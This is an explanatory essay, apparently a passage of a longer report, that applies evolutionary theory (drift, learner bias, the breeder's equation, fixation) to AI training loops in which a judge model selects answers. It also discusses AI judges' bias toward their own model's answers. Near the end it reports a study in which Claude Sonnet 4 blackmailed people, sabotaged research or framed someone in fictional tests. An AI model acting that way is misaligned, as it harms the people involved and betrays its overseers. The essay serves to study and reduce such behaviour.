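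The theorem covers two training methods. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, samples an answer and makes it more likely in proportion to its reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers and scores each against the group's average. With small enough steps and no penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, a model trained with either method ends up giving all its probability to one good answer, even if all the good answers start out equally likely.

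REINFORCE rewards only the answers that are sampled. When a good answer happens to be sampled, it becomes more likely to be sampled again, at the expense of the others, including equally good ones. GRPO makes no update when every answer in the group is correct. When the group includes a bad answer, each good answer is reinforced in proportion to how often it appears in the group, so the most common good answers are reinforced most.

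The theorem is probably too strong for REINFORCE. Once the bad answer has nearly disappeared, the average change in each good answer's logit is close to zero, and the published proof relies on an inequality that fails in that case. Another good answer may therefore overtake the leading one. Overtaking becomes extremely rare, because the model draws the leading answer almost every time and each of those draws changes very little. The practical conclusion still holds, because one answer has almost all the probability at nearly any late point in training.

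With a KL penalty, REINFORCE instead keeps the good answers in their original proportions. This preserves variety but cannot restore what earlier training removed. Dang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning had already removed a lot of variety. They sampled 100 solutions to each maths problem from Gemma-2-2B, and the longer the model had been fine-tuned, the more its solutions converged on a single line of reasoning.

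A phrase can therefore win even if the judge has no preference for it, and a phrase that wins in every replicate may do so only because it started out more common.

### Learner bias

The Wright–Fisher model assumes that the successor copies its data faithfully on average, so it leaves out learner bias. Cognitive scientists study this third force through iterated learning, in which each person or program learns from the output of the one before, as in a game of telephone.

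In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain ends up. Each learner has a prior, which is a probability for every possible language before any data arrive. The prior covers everything that makes a language easier or harder to learn. The learner hears data $d$ and updates the probability of each language $h$ by Bayes' rule, $P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$. It then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

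They proved that the probability of a learner speaking a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard, as long as the chain can move between all the languages. The influence of the first data fades because they are a single piece of evidence, while the prior affects every step.

In their two-language example, suppose the languages agree about half of all objects, speakers err 5% of the time, and each learner hears one utterance. The prior gives the first language a probability of 60%. Even if the chain starts with a speaker of the second language, a learner five generations later already has about a 59% chance of speaking the first.

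So far, learner bias has led to a mixture rather than fixation. The result changes if each learner adopts the most probable language instead of picking at random. In the same example, the first language then reaches about 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%, so even a slight bias toward it makes it nearly universal. Griffiths and Kalish note that the gradient descent used to train neural networks can sometimes be interpreted as this second kind of learning, which suggests that language models may amplify their biases.

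The speed depends on how much data each learner sees. Blythe describes a result by Reali and Griffiths that adds a prior to the Wright–Fisher model, where it acts like mutation. In a slightly more general form, suppose the prior counts as much as $w$ extra answers, of which a share $b$ have the trait. Then

$$
\mathbb{E}[p' \mid p] = \frac{Np + wb}{N + w}
$$

If $w$ is 10, five rounds of training close about 5% of the gap between $p$ and $b$ with 1,000 answers per round, and about 60% with 50. Smaller training sets therefore increase both drift and the effect of learner bias. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that lengthening training sessions slightly and steadily is enough to keep a chain of learners from losing what the first teacher taught.

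The settings used to generate text can have a similar effect. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.8, a 60:40 choice between two words becomes roughly 62:38. If each successor copied the previous model's output exactly and was sampled at the same temperature, the more common word would reach 98% after ten rounds, without a judge or any bias in learning.

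Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, found something similar in image models. They repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on its own pictures and varied the guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. High settings exaggerated fine detail from round to round, and low settings blurred the pictures. A model of selection fitted these results well, even though no one was choosing between pictures. At the highest of the three settings they modelled, the results were as if someone had kept only the 5% of pictures with the most fine detail.

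### Evidence from language models

Model collapse is the progressive degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models. Rare content tends to disappear first, and the output becomes less varied. Yoon and colleagues interpret the loss of diversity in language models as fixation by drift. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) argues instead that what people usually call drift is text adapting to the model's preferences. Drift should scatter replicates, whereas the model's preferences (learner bias) should move them the same way from different starting points.

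Ren, Guo and colleagues tested the second prediction in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They extended the theory to show that if each learner in a chain adopts the most probable hypothesis, the chain will concentrate on one that the prior favours, at least locally. A filter between rounds can change the outcome by excluding some hypotheses.

In one experiment, a language model saw 20 acronyms with the words they stood for, wrote 20 more, and passed those to a fresh copy of itself. Models tend to prefer common words, so the researchers counted how many acronyms were themselves common English words. When 2 of the original 20 were common words, the share rose from 10% to 44%. When 4 were, it rose from 20% to about 94%, and when 10 were, it rose from 50% to 96%.

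Drift can be strong with 20 examples per round, but it would have left the average shares at 20%, 50% and 10%. The consistent rise is much better evidence of learner bias than of drift. A filter that passed on only uncommon acronyms held the shares at 25%, 50% and 22%.

In another experiment, the models inferred which of five objects switched on a light. Ren and colleagues planted a bias by naming one object "screen" and telling the model to turn off the screen after the experiment. In 80% of runs with copying alone, one version of GPT-3.5 ended with a rule in which the screen did not trigger the light, but none of those rules explained all eight original examples. When an external program checked each rule against those examples, 55% of runs ended with a rule that met both conditions.

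The models in these two experiments learned from examples in their prompts, and their weights did not change. The researchers also trained the weights of Llama-2-7B with repeated DPO, and its answers kept getting longer. That result is harder to interpret because a judge model chose answers for helpfulness and may have preferred long ones. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth, so its preference did matter.

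In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied how weights change without a judge. They had LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B write 50,000 passages per round for ten rounds. Each round restarted from the original model, and they repeated every condition with five random seeds.

LLaMA-2's English became more regular. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 means every verb form is regular, and irregular forms fell by 42.7%. Rare irregular forms disappeared first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third round, while "went" mostly survived all ten. German and Turkish also became more regular. Among sentence constructions, the rarest quarter kept 32% of their original diversity and the most common quarter kept 88%.

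Drift could explain the loss of rare constructions, but it would not make verbs more regular in all three languages. The clearest sign of learner bias came from a measure of how consistently similar meanings take similar grammatical forms. With natural text as the starting point, the measure rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third round and then fell to 0.31. With artificial text that had no irregularities, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The two starting points led to nearly the same result, as the theory of iterated learning predicts.

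The researchers also tried filtering the passages. Keeping a random 70% made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence about drift, because cutting 50,000 passages to 35,000 increases sampling scatter by only about 20%. Keeping the best 70%, as scored by a larger model on tasks such as question answering, held the measure at 0.48.

Part of the effect may come from how Guo and colleagues generated the text. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and cut off the least likely words, and both choices disfavor rare forms in every round. The rise and fall also appeared at a temperature of 1, though it peaked a round later, so temperature cannot be the whole explanation. They also caution that fine-tuning and Bayesian learning are structurally similar but not mathematically equivalent.

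Loss of variety and a shift in one direction can also have separate causes. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own output, and its text became increasingly right-leaning politically. The shift continued even when countermeasures limited model collapse, and the two effects were associated with different sets of neurons.

Learner bias varies too much between traits for any single rate to serve as a baseline. For instance, Roe and colleagues found that traits mostly persisted or faded under repeated supervised fine-tuning. The best baseline for a trait is a second copy of the loop that keeps the same number of answers, selected at random instead of by the judge. Both loops have the same sources of drift and learner bias, so a consistent difference between them can be attributed to the judge.

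## Measuring how strongly a judge selects for a trait

Comparing a loop with a copy that selects at random shows what the judge contributed, but the developer has to train two series of models. The developer can get much of the same information earlier by comparing the answers the judge kept with the full pool of candidates. Breeders have long used the same comparison on plants and livestock to predict the traits of the next generation.

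### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that divides any change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) introduces it with one of Price's own examples. A shopper picks the good apples from a grocer's stock, and this selection makes the average quality in the basket higher than it was on the shelf. If the shopper's handling also bruises the apples, that loss of quality belongs to the second part, because it has nothing to do with which apples were picked.

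For a training loop, let $z_i$ be the trait value of answer $i$ in the pool, for example 1 if it contains a compliment and 0 if it doesn't. Let $w_i$ be its relative fitness, the number of times it enters the training data divided by the average for the pool, and let $\Delta z_i$ be the difference between answer $i$ and whatever descends from it. The next generation's average counts each descendant in proportion to its parent's fitness, so it equals $\mathbb{E}[w(z+\Delta z)]$. Subtracting the old average $\bar z$ and applying the definition of covariance gives the Price equation:

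$$
\bar z_{\text{new}} - \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]
$$

If the judge keeps some answers once each and discards the others, the covariance term equals the trait's average among the kept answers minus its average in the whole pool. This difference is the selection differential, $S$, and it measures the effect of the judge's choice.

The other term describes transmission. Answers in a loop have no descendants of their own, but one can treat the new model's average as the descendant of every kept answer. The term then equals the new model's average minus the average of the answers it trained on, so it includes any learner bias.

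Suppose 100 of the 2,000 answers in a pool contain a compliment, and the judge keeps 1,000 answers, including 80 of those 100. The share goes from 5% in the pool to 8% in the training data, so $S$ is 3 percentage points. If the new model gives compliments in 7% of its answers, the transmission term is −1 point and the total change is 2 points.

The Price equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing without added assumptions. In *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, Queller (2017) ranks it as the most fundamental theorem of evolution, partly because it needs so few assumptions. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies it beyond biology, to learning algorithms.

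Chance affects both the covariance term and the transmission term. Queller notes that the covariance term technically includes drift, since a judge with no preference will still keep a slightly higher or lower proportion of compliments than the pool contains. The transmission term combines learner bias with the effects of stopping training early and of the random seed. A loop that selects at random also helps here, because its covariance term averages zero over many rounds, so any remaining systematic change must come from transmission.

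Mann argues that selection changes whole distributions, so measuring only the average can also miss it. A judge that prefers medium-length answers might eliminate very short and very long ones but leave the average length unchanged, so the selection differential for length would be zero.

### The breeder's equation

To get a forecast, one has to assume something about transmission. The simplest assumption is that the new model covers a fixed fraction $h^2$ of the distance between the old average and the average of its training answers. It then falls short of the training average by $(1-h^2)S$, so the Price equation becomes

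$$
R = S - (1-h^2)\,S = h^2 S
$$

where $R$ is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next. This is the breeder's equation, and $h^2$ is the heritability.

Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, derives the breeder's equation from the regression of offspring on their parents. For example, if the heritability of height in a herd is 0.4 and a breeder chooses parents that average 10 cm above the herd, the calves will average 4 cm above it. The rest of the parents' advantage came from causes such as good feeding, which calves don't inherit.

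A model may fall short of its training data because it trained too briefly or because it had a strong prior. The extended Wright–Fisher model, in which a prior counts as much as some number of extra answers, covers the second case. Write $c$ for that number and $b$ for the trait's share among those imaginary answers. If the trait's share is $p$ in the pool and $p+S$ in the $N$ training answers, then

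$$
R = \frac{N}{N+c}\,S + \frac{c}{N+c}\,(b-p)
$$

The fraction in front of $S$ is the heritability. With $c = 10$, it is 0.99 for 1,000 training answers and 0.83 for 50. The remainder is learner bias. *An exact form of the breeder's equation* similarly splits the total change in organisms into the breeder's linear response, three kinds of transmission bias, and a spurious response that only looks like selection.

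After a round, a developer can estimate heritability by dividing $R$ by $S$, which gives two thirds in the compliment example. The ratio can exceed 1 in a loop, because training sometimes exaggerates a pattern. DPO makes this especially likely, because its loss can keep falling after the model shows the trait more strongly than the chosen answers do on average.

The breeder's equation also assumes that the response is linear. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter, shows that when the response is curved, two groups of parents with the same average trait value can have different offspring. Likewise, training on a mix of fawning and blunt answers might produce a different model from training on answers that are all mildly flattering, even if the average flattery is the same.

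Another assumption is that every selected parent contributes equally. Training often gives each token (a word or part of a word) the same weight, so a 300-word answer counts about three times as much as a 100-word one. If the judge keeps one answer of each length and only the longer one contains a compliment, answers with compliments make up 50% of the kept answers but 75% of the words. The textbook's correction for unequal numbers of offspring, which weights each parent by its contribution, also works for length.

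### Spread, agreement and intensity

Nobody can calculate $S$ until the judge has chosen, and the number alone doesn't explain why selection was strong or weak. Splitting it into three factors helps with both problems:

$$
S = i\, r\, \sigma
$$

The spread, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidates. The agreement, $r$, is the correlation between the judge's scores and the trait. The intensity, $i$, depends on how many candidates the judge keeps. The formula holds if the scores and the trait are jointly normal and the judge keeps the highest scorers. It has the same form as Walsh's general version of the breeder's equation, in which a breeder selects animals by any measure that correlates with what they will pass on.

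To measure spread and agreement, a developer scores every candidate for the trait, calculates both quantities for each prompt, and averages them over the prompts. Calculating them over all the prompts at once would give the wrong answer if the judge chooses separately for each prompt. Suppose a model always takes a gamble on half of its prompts and never on the other half. It gambles 50% of the time overall, but the candidates for any one prompt are all the same, so their spread is zero and even a judge that always prefers gambling can't change how often the model gambles.

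For a trait scored from 0 to 1, with a spread of 0.4 and an agreement of 0.5, the expected shift is about $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. If the pool averages 0.3, the kept answers should average about 0.5, and so should the next model if it copies them faithfully. If a judge picked two of six candidates at random for each of 100 prompts, the selection differential would have a standard deviation of about 0.025, so chance would rarely produce a shift as large as 0.2.

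This calculation leaves out the intensity, which makes little difference when the judge keeps two candidates out of six. In six random draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the second highest 0.64, according to the table *Expected values of normal order statistics*. The top two therefore average about 0.95, and including that factor changes the forecast only from 0.20 to 0.19. Estimating the standard deviation from the six candidates with the standard sample formula makes the factor almost exactly 1, because the formula tends to give slightly low values for small samples.

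Other ways of choosing need the factor:

| What the judge keeps | Intensity | Predicted shift (spread 0.4, agreement 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Top 3 of 6 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Top 2 of 6 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Best of 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| Best of 6 | 1.27 | 0.25 |
| Best of 16 | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| Top 5% of a very large pool | 2.06 | 0.41 |

Selection intensity depends on the size of the pool as well as the share kept. Keeping the best of four and keeping the top quarter of a very large pool both discard 75% of the answers, but the intensity is 1.03 in the small pool and 1.27 in the large one. Generating more answers has diminishing returns. Going from the best of 6 to the best of 16 takes about 2.7 times as many answers and increases the shift by only 39%. Keeping fewer answers from the same pool increases intensity without requiring more answers to be generated, but it shrinks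 the training set and so increases drift.

Traits that are either present or absent don't follow a normal distribution, and their factor depends on how common the trait already is. Suppose a judge always prefers the trait and keeps two of six answers. If two of the six have the trait, selection raises its share from 33% to 100%. Dividing that rise by the spread of 0.47 gives a factor of 1.41. If five of the six have it, the share rises only from 83% to 100%, and dividing by the spread of 0.37 gives a factor of 0.45. Spread times agreement can therefore overstate selection considerably when nearly all answers already have the trait.

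Some training loops weight answers by their scores instead of discarding the worst. Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, shows that $S$ equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, no matter how fitness varies. A developer can divide the training weights by their average to get relative fitnesses, then calculate $S$ from them without an intensity table.

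### The value dynamics experiment

A July 2026 experiment on value dynamics tested these quantities in real loops. It was one person's five-week project on small models, but it covered several hundred rounds.

The researcher fine-tuned versions of two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. Risk preference was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky gamble. For insecure code, the model answered three fixed questions about its own coding habits, and its frozen base model scored how insecure those habits sounded from 0 to 1. This score reflects what the model reports about its code, which may differ from the code it would write.

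In each round, every prompt had a pool of six candidate answers. The judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two candidates it preferred. The model then trained on the kept answers by SFT, and the researcher measured the trait again on held-out prompts. The loops differed in their judges and in the sources of their candidates and alternatives.

The simplest forecast was that the next model's trait would equal the average among the kept answers. In terms of the breeder's equation, this assumes a heritability of 1 and no learner bias, so there are no parameters to fit. Over 340 rounds, the forecast was off by an average of 0.081 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. This improvement of just over a third is modest, partly because the trait changed little in many rounds.

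Spread times agreement accounted for 80% of the variance in the selection differential ($R^2 = 0.80$) over the 367 rounds with recorded judge scores. A close match is expected because the selection differential is a covariance by definition. Still, the result shows that leaving out the intensity factor was acceptable when two of six answers were kept, even for traits that weren't normally distributed. The forecast of the next model is a stronger test of the theory, because training could have moved the model away from the average of the kept answers.

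Forecasts of whole runs were much more accurate than assuming no change. The researcher measured spread, agreement and the make-up of the pool in the first round, then applied the one-round rule repeatedly without updating those measurements. The forecasts of each run's endpoint were off by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The forecast error grew from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead, while the error from assuming no change grew from 0.31 to 0.43.

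Most of the movement happened in the first rounds, and then the runs levelled off. Selection tends to reduce the variation it acts on, because a trait that nearly every answer shows, or that hardly any does, varies little between answers. Walsh warns breeders that measurements from the starting population predict well for a few generations but eventually lose their predictive power. Here, the starting measurements evidently remained predictive over the four rounds.

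The researcher then added noise to the forecast from three sources: the trait was measured from a limited number of answers, the judge's choices varied around the product of spread and agreement, and training brought the model near the average of the kept answers but not exactly to it. The simulated runs accumulated 0.709 of round-to-round change (0.648 in the real runs), reversed direction 1.22 times per run (1.20 in the real runs), and had final values with a standard deviation of 0.387 (0.370 in the real runs). The similar amount of movement was partly to be expected, because the researcher set the size of the noise from the errors in the real runs. The ranges meant to contain 80% of final values contained 89%, so they were somewhat too wide.

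Two interventions tested whether changing spread or agreement would change the outcome. In one loop, the candidates had become so similar that the trait had stopped changing. Adding answers from the base model restored some spread, and the trait moved in the direction the judge preferred. In another loop, risk preference had risen almost to the top of the scale under a base-model judge. The researcher replaced that judge with a rule that always picked the least risky answer, which set the agreement to −1, and risk preference then fell. Both results fit the theory, but each comes from a single experiment.

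The loops were short and used only SFT on a few selected answers, so the numbers may not carry over to DPO or reinforcement learning. Forecast errors came mainly from changes in agreement during a run. The correlation between a judge's scores and a trait depends on the pool, which changes with every round of training. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, these changes made the trait rise in some runs and fall in others. A small random difference early in a run can therefore change the direction of selection later, which can't be predicted by holding agreement constant.

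Some evidence suggests that preference data can also predict the effects of DPO. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. They predicted the DPO changes without training a model, by measuring how far differences in the model's internal activations on the preference data pointed toward each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. This is good evidence that the method can predict which values will change most, but a rank correlation doesn't test whether the predicted sizes are right.

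### When selection outweighs chance

The breeder's equation predicts the average change, but luck also affects whether a rare trait spreads to every answer or disappears. To account for both selection and luck, let $s$ be the trait's selective advantage, meaning that answers with the trait enter the training data $1+s$ times as often as answers without it. If $s$ is small and the model copies its data faithfully, the trait's share rises by about $s\,p(1-p)$ per round, so a developer can estimate $s$ as $S/[p(1-p)]$.

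Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, treated a gene's frequency $x$ as changing continuously, by an average of $M(x)$ per generation with variance $V(x)$. A gene that starts at frequency $p$ then reaches fixation with probability

$$
u(p) = \frac{\int_0^p G(x)\,dx}{\int_0^1 G(x)\,dx}, \qquad G(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\int \frac{2M(x)}{V(x)}\,dx\Bigr)
$$

A pool of answers resembles a haploid population, in which each individual carries one copy of a gene. In that case $M = s\,x(1-x)$ and, from the Wright–Fisher model, $V = x(1-x)/N$. The ratio $2M/V$ is then just $2Ns$ at every frequency, and the integrals give

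$$
u(p) = \frac{1-e^{-2Nsp}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}
$$

For a loop, $N$ should be the effective population size.

When $N = 100$ and a compliment initially appears in 5% of answers, its probability of fixation under pure drift ($s = 0$) is 0.05. The probability rises to about 0.11 if $s$ is 0.01 and to about 0.63 if $s$ is 0.1. If the judge selects slightly against compliments, so that $s$ is −0.01, the probability falls to about 0.016.

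An advantage of 0.1 is hard to detect in a single round because it raises the expected share of compliments only from 5% to about 5.5%, while the standard deviation due to chance is 2.2 percentage points. But it makes fixation nearly thirteen times as likely as it would be under drift alone.

For a given starting frequency, $N$ and $s$ affect the result only through their product. Selection dominates when $Ns$ is well above 1, or well below −1 for a trait the judge disfavours. When $Ns$ is close to zero, the trait's frequency changes almost as if the judge had no preference. *Adaptive fixations* (2024), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with simulated populations that start with two variants at equal frequency. The variants took over about equally often when $Ns$ was 0.1, but the disfavoured one never did when $Ns$ was 10.

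A favoured trait is most likely to be lost while it is rare. *Fixation of new alleles* calculates that when $Ns$ is 10, a trait has an even chance of fixation once it reaches 3.5% of the population. A disfavoured trait with $Ns$ of −10 would have to reach 96.5% by luck to have the same chance.

A trait that is likely to reach fixation may still take many rounds to get there. The odds that an answer has the trait, $p/(1-p)$, grow by a factor of $1+s$ per round, and they must grow 361-fold for the trait to go from 5% to 95% of answers. That takes about 62 rounds if $s$ is 0.1, and nine if $s$ is 1. An experiment of three to five rounds can therefore show a rare trait approaching fixation only if the judge's preference is very strong.

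Such strong preferences are quite possible in a loop. A share that rises from 30% to 50% in one round, as in the example with a spread of 0.4 and an agreement of 0.5, implies an $s$ of about 1.3. Kimura's formula is only a rough guide for values this large because it assumes small changes per generation. Still, even a few dozen independent answers would be enough for selection to dominate.

Kimura also considered an advantage that fluctuates randomly between generations, and found that even a very large population can then lose a gene that is favoured on average. If the average advantage is a tenth of the variance, a gene at a frequency of 1% has only about a 3% chance of fixation. A judge whose agreement with a trait keeps changing could have a similar effect, and training on more answers per round would not prevent it. The comparison is loose, because agreement in a loop depends on the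 current pool and doesn't vary independently from round to round.

### Correlated response

Selecting for one trait usually changes others too. Walsh describes an experiment that selected fruit flies for more or fewer bristles on the abdomen. After 25 generations, the high line averaged 33.4 abdominal bristles and the low line 2.4. The high line also had more sternopleural bristles, which grow on the side of the thorax, averaging 26.4 to the low line's 12.8, although these lines were not selected for that trait. Geneticists call this a correlated response.

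The breeder's equation extends to several traits if one collects the selection differentials in a vector $\mathbf{S}$ and the responses in a vector $\mathbf{R}$:

$$
\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{G}\mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{S} = \mathbf{G}\boldsymbol{\beta}
$$

The matrix $\mathbf{P}$ holds the variances and covariances of the traits as they appear in the population, and $\mathbf{G}$ holds those of the parts that offspring inherit. The vector $\boldsymbol{\beta} = \mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{S}$ is the selection gradient, which measures the selection on each trait with the others held constant. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives the equation for two traits, in which the response of the first trait is its heritable variance times $\beta_1$ plus its heritable covariance with the second trait times $\beta_2$.

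Length is a likely source of correlated responses, since many habits make an answer longer and answers grew longer in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop. Suppose that length and the amount of praise in an answer have a correlation of 0.5 in the pool, and that the kept answers are above average by 0.6 standard deviations in length and 0.3 in praise. Multiplying these differences by $\mathbf{P}^{-1}$ gives a gradient of 0.6 for length and zero for praise, so praise is spreading only because it comes with length. If the model copies its training data faithfully, praise will still rise by 0.3 standard deviations in the next round. Removing the judge's preference for length would stop this rise, but instructing it to ignore praise would have no effect.

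The gradient can correct only for measured traits. If the judge rewards detail rather than length, but detailed explanations tend to be long, an analysis that includes length but not detail will wrongly show direct selection for length.

Traits can also move together because the model learns them together, even if they don't vary together in the pool. The breeder's $\mathbf{G}$ has no exact counterpart in a neural network, but a developer can estimate $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{P}^{-1}$ as a whole by training on data in which one trait's average has changed and measuring every trait afterward. In the fly experiment, the researchers also selected other lines for sternopleural bristles, and they calculated a genetic correlation of 0.37 by comparing the direct and correlated responses. A developer could do the same calculation with two loops that start from the same model and select for different traits.

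Walsh also notes that one can treat the same characteristic in two environments as two traits. A model's behaviour under two different prompts fits this description, and OpenAI's goblins are a documented example. The reward that favoured creature words applied only when the prompt asked for the "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins, as one would expect from direct selection in one environment. But when OpenAI tracked the words during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, even though the reward applied only with it. An audit of only the rewarded answers would have missed the increase in the others.

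## Checking whether an AI judge favours its own model's answers

Self-preference bias is an AI judge's tendency to give its own model's answers better marks than they deserve. Researchers have measured it many times. In a training loop, this bias could select for correlated traits by spreading whatever distinguishes those answers from the rest of the pool. The effect depends on who wrote the answers in the pool.

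### AI feedback from 2022 to 2026

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known early form of AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests using a list of written principles, then fine-tuned it on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People still labelled the comparisons for helpfulness. A year later, Lee and colleagues compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with training on human labels, and human raters liked the two methods' summaries and helpful dialogue about equally.

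In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts. The researchers formed 382 pairs of answers to the same prompt, leaving out pairs that differed in length by more than 100 characters. A judge model compared each pair twice, and the researchers kept the 307 pairs on which its two verdicts agreed. They used these labels for DPO. The first round used 89 pairs and took four and a half minutes of computing time. A measure of repetition in the model's answers, the fault that judges had cited most, fell from 0.114 to zero.

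Anthropic has also adapted Constitutional AI to train character. Claude writes messages relevant to a desired trait, produces several answers to each, and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic then trains a preference model on the rankings. In January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude also uses its constitution to write several other kinds of training data, including example conversations and answers.

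*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering answers with rewriting them as ways to reduce how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional test scenarios. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts that had passed a judge model's check lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with Anthropic's preference model worked even less well. The researchers think the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at identifying the right behaviour in these situations.

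Their best dataset consisted of advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted each answer, then reread it beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Leaving out the rewriting raised the rate of bad behaviour from about 1% to 19%. Rewriting adds new variants to the pool of answers. A filter can only change the frequencies of answers already there, and it is even weaker if it shares the model's blind spots.

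### When authorship can affect selection

Roe and colleagues note that post-training uses earlier models either to write candidate answers or to rank them. In Constitutional AI, the character rankings and the small Qwen run, one model wrote all the candidates for a given prompt, so authorship can't affect which ones the judge keeps.

The judge can still select for any trait that does vary between answers. Some of the Qwen model's answers were more repetitive than others, and training on the judge's choices removed the repetition. The judge had less opportunity to select for length, because the researchers had excluded pairs with large differences in length.

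Authorship matters in a mixed pool, which might also contain answers from an older version, a competitor's model or people. Suppose that a share $q$ of the answers come from the judge's own model, and that the judge compares random pairs and keeps one answer from each. In a pair with one answer of each kind, it chooses its own model's answer with probability $\tfrac12 + b$. Pairs of two own answers make up $q^2$ of the total and mixed pairs make up $2q(1-q)$, so the share of own answers among those kept is

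$$
q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q)\left(\tfrac12 + b\right) = q + 2bq(1-q)
$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, the share rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Now suppose that 60% of the model's own answers contain a compliment, against 20% of the others. If the judge pays no attention to the compliments themselves, their frequency changes by

$$
p' - p = 2bq(1-q)\,(t_{\text{own}} - t_{\text{other}})
$$

where $t_{\text{own}}$ and $t_{\text{other}}$ are the frequencies in the two groups. The frequency rises only from 0.40 in the pool to 0.42 among the kept answers, a selection differential of two percentage points. Even a judge that always chose its own model's answer would raise it only to 0.50.

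The model started at 60%, so training on these answers makes it give compliments less often. If each round's pool is again half new answers from the model and half from the same outside source, and training copies the data faithfully, the gap between their compliment rates shrinks to 55% of its former size each round, compared with 50% without the bias. Self-preference here slows the model's convergence on the outside source but doesn't reverse it.

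The result is different if the kept answers themselves form the next pool. The model's own answers can then take over the pool without compliments becoming universal. The model's share passes 95% in the fourteenth round, but the frequency of compliments levels off near 60% because that is how often the model's answers contained them in the first place.

When a judge prefers the trait itself, the trait's frequency has no such ceiling. If the judge chooses the answer with a compliment 60% of the time when only one of the two contains one, the same formula applies with the trait's frequency in place of $q$. In a pool written entirely by the model, the share of answers with compliments rises from 60% to 64.8% in one round and continues toward 100%.

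If a judge isn't told who wrote an answer, only features of the text can lead it to favour its own model's answers, and many such features also vary among one model's answers. One of them may be familiar wording. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found in 2024 that AI judges rated answers with low perplexity, meaning wording that a language model can easily predict, more highly than people did. If all the answers came from one model, such a judge would tend to keep the most typical ones. Repeated rounds could then make common habits more common, much as sampling at a low temperature does.

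### Separating the bias from real quality

Work on self-preference largely goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), in which models compared news summaries. The models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more strongly.

A model that writes better summaries than its rivals should prefer its own, so a high rate of votes for itself is weak evidence of bias. Later researchers therefore looked at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two. In mathematics and programming, they could find these cases by checking the answers. For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used a panel of other models to decide which answer was better.

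A judge may still vote for its own wrong answer by guesswork, because a question it answered wrongly is probably also hard for it to judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) adds a control for this. It takes comparisons between a judge's inferior answer and a better one from a reference model, replaces the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer, and has the judge vote again. Only the difference between how often the judge votes for its own inferior answer and how often it votes for the other model's counts as self-preference.

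When the control was applied to four earlier sets of experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in all, only 10.4% of the measured bias remained, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On one of the news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary 47% of the time, but other models' inferior summaries about 70% of the time.

Some judges did keep a large bias. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than wrong answers from other models. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias, which matters because developers have good reason to use capable judges. But capable models make fewer mistakes, so there is less data on them, and the Llama estimate comes from just 58 questions.

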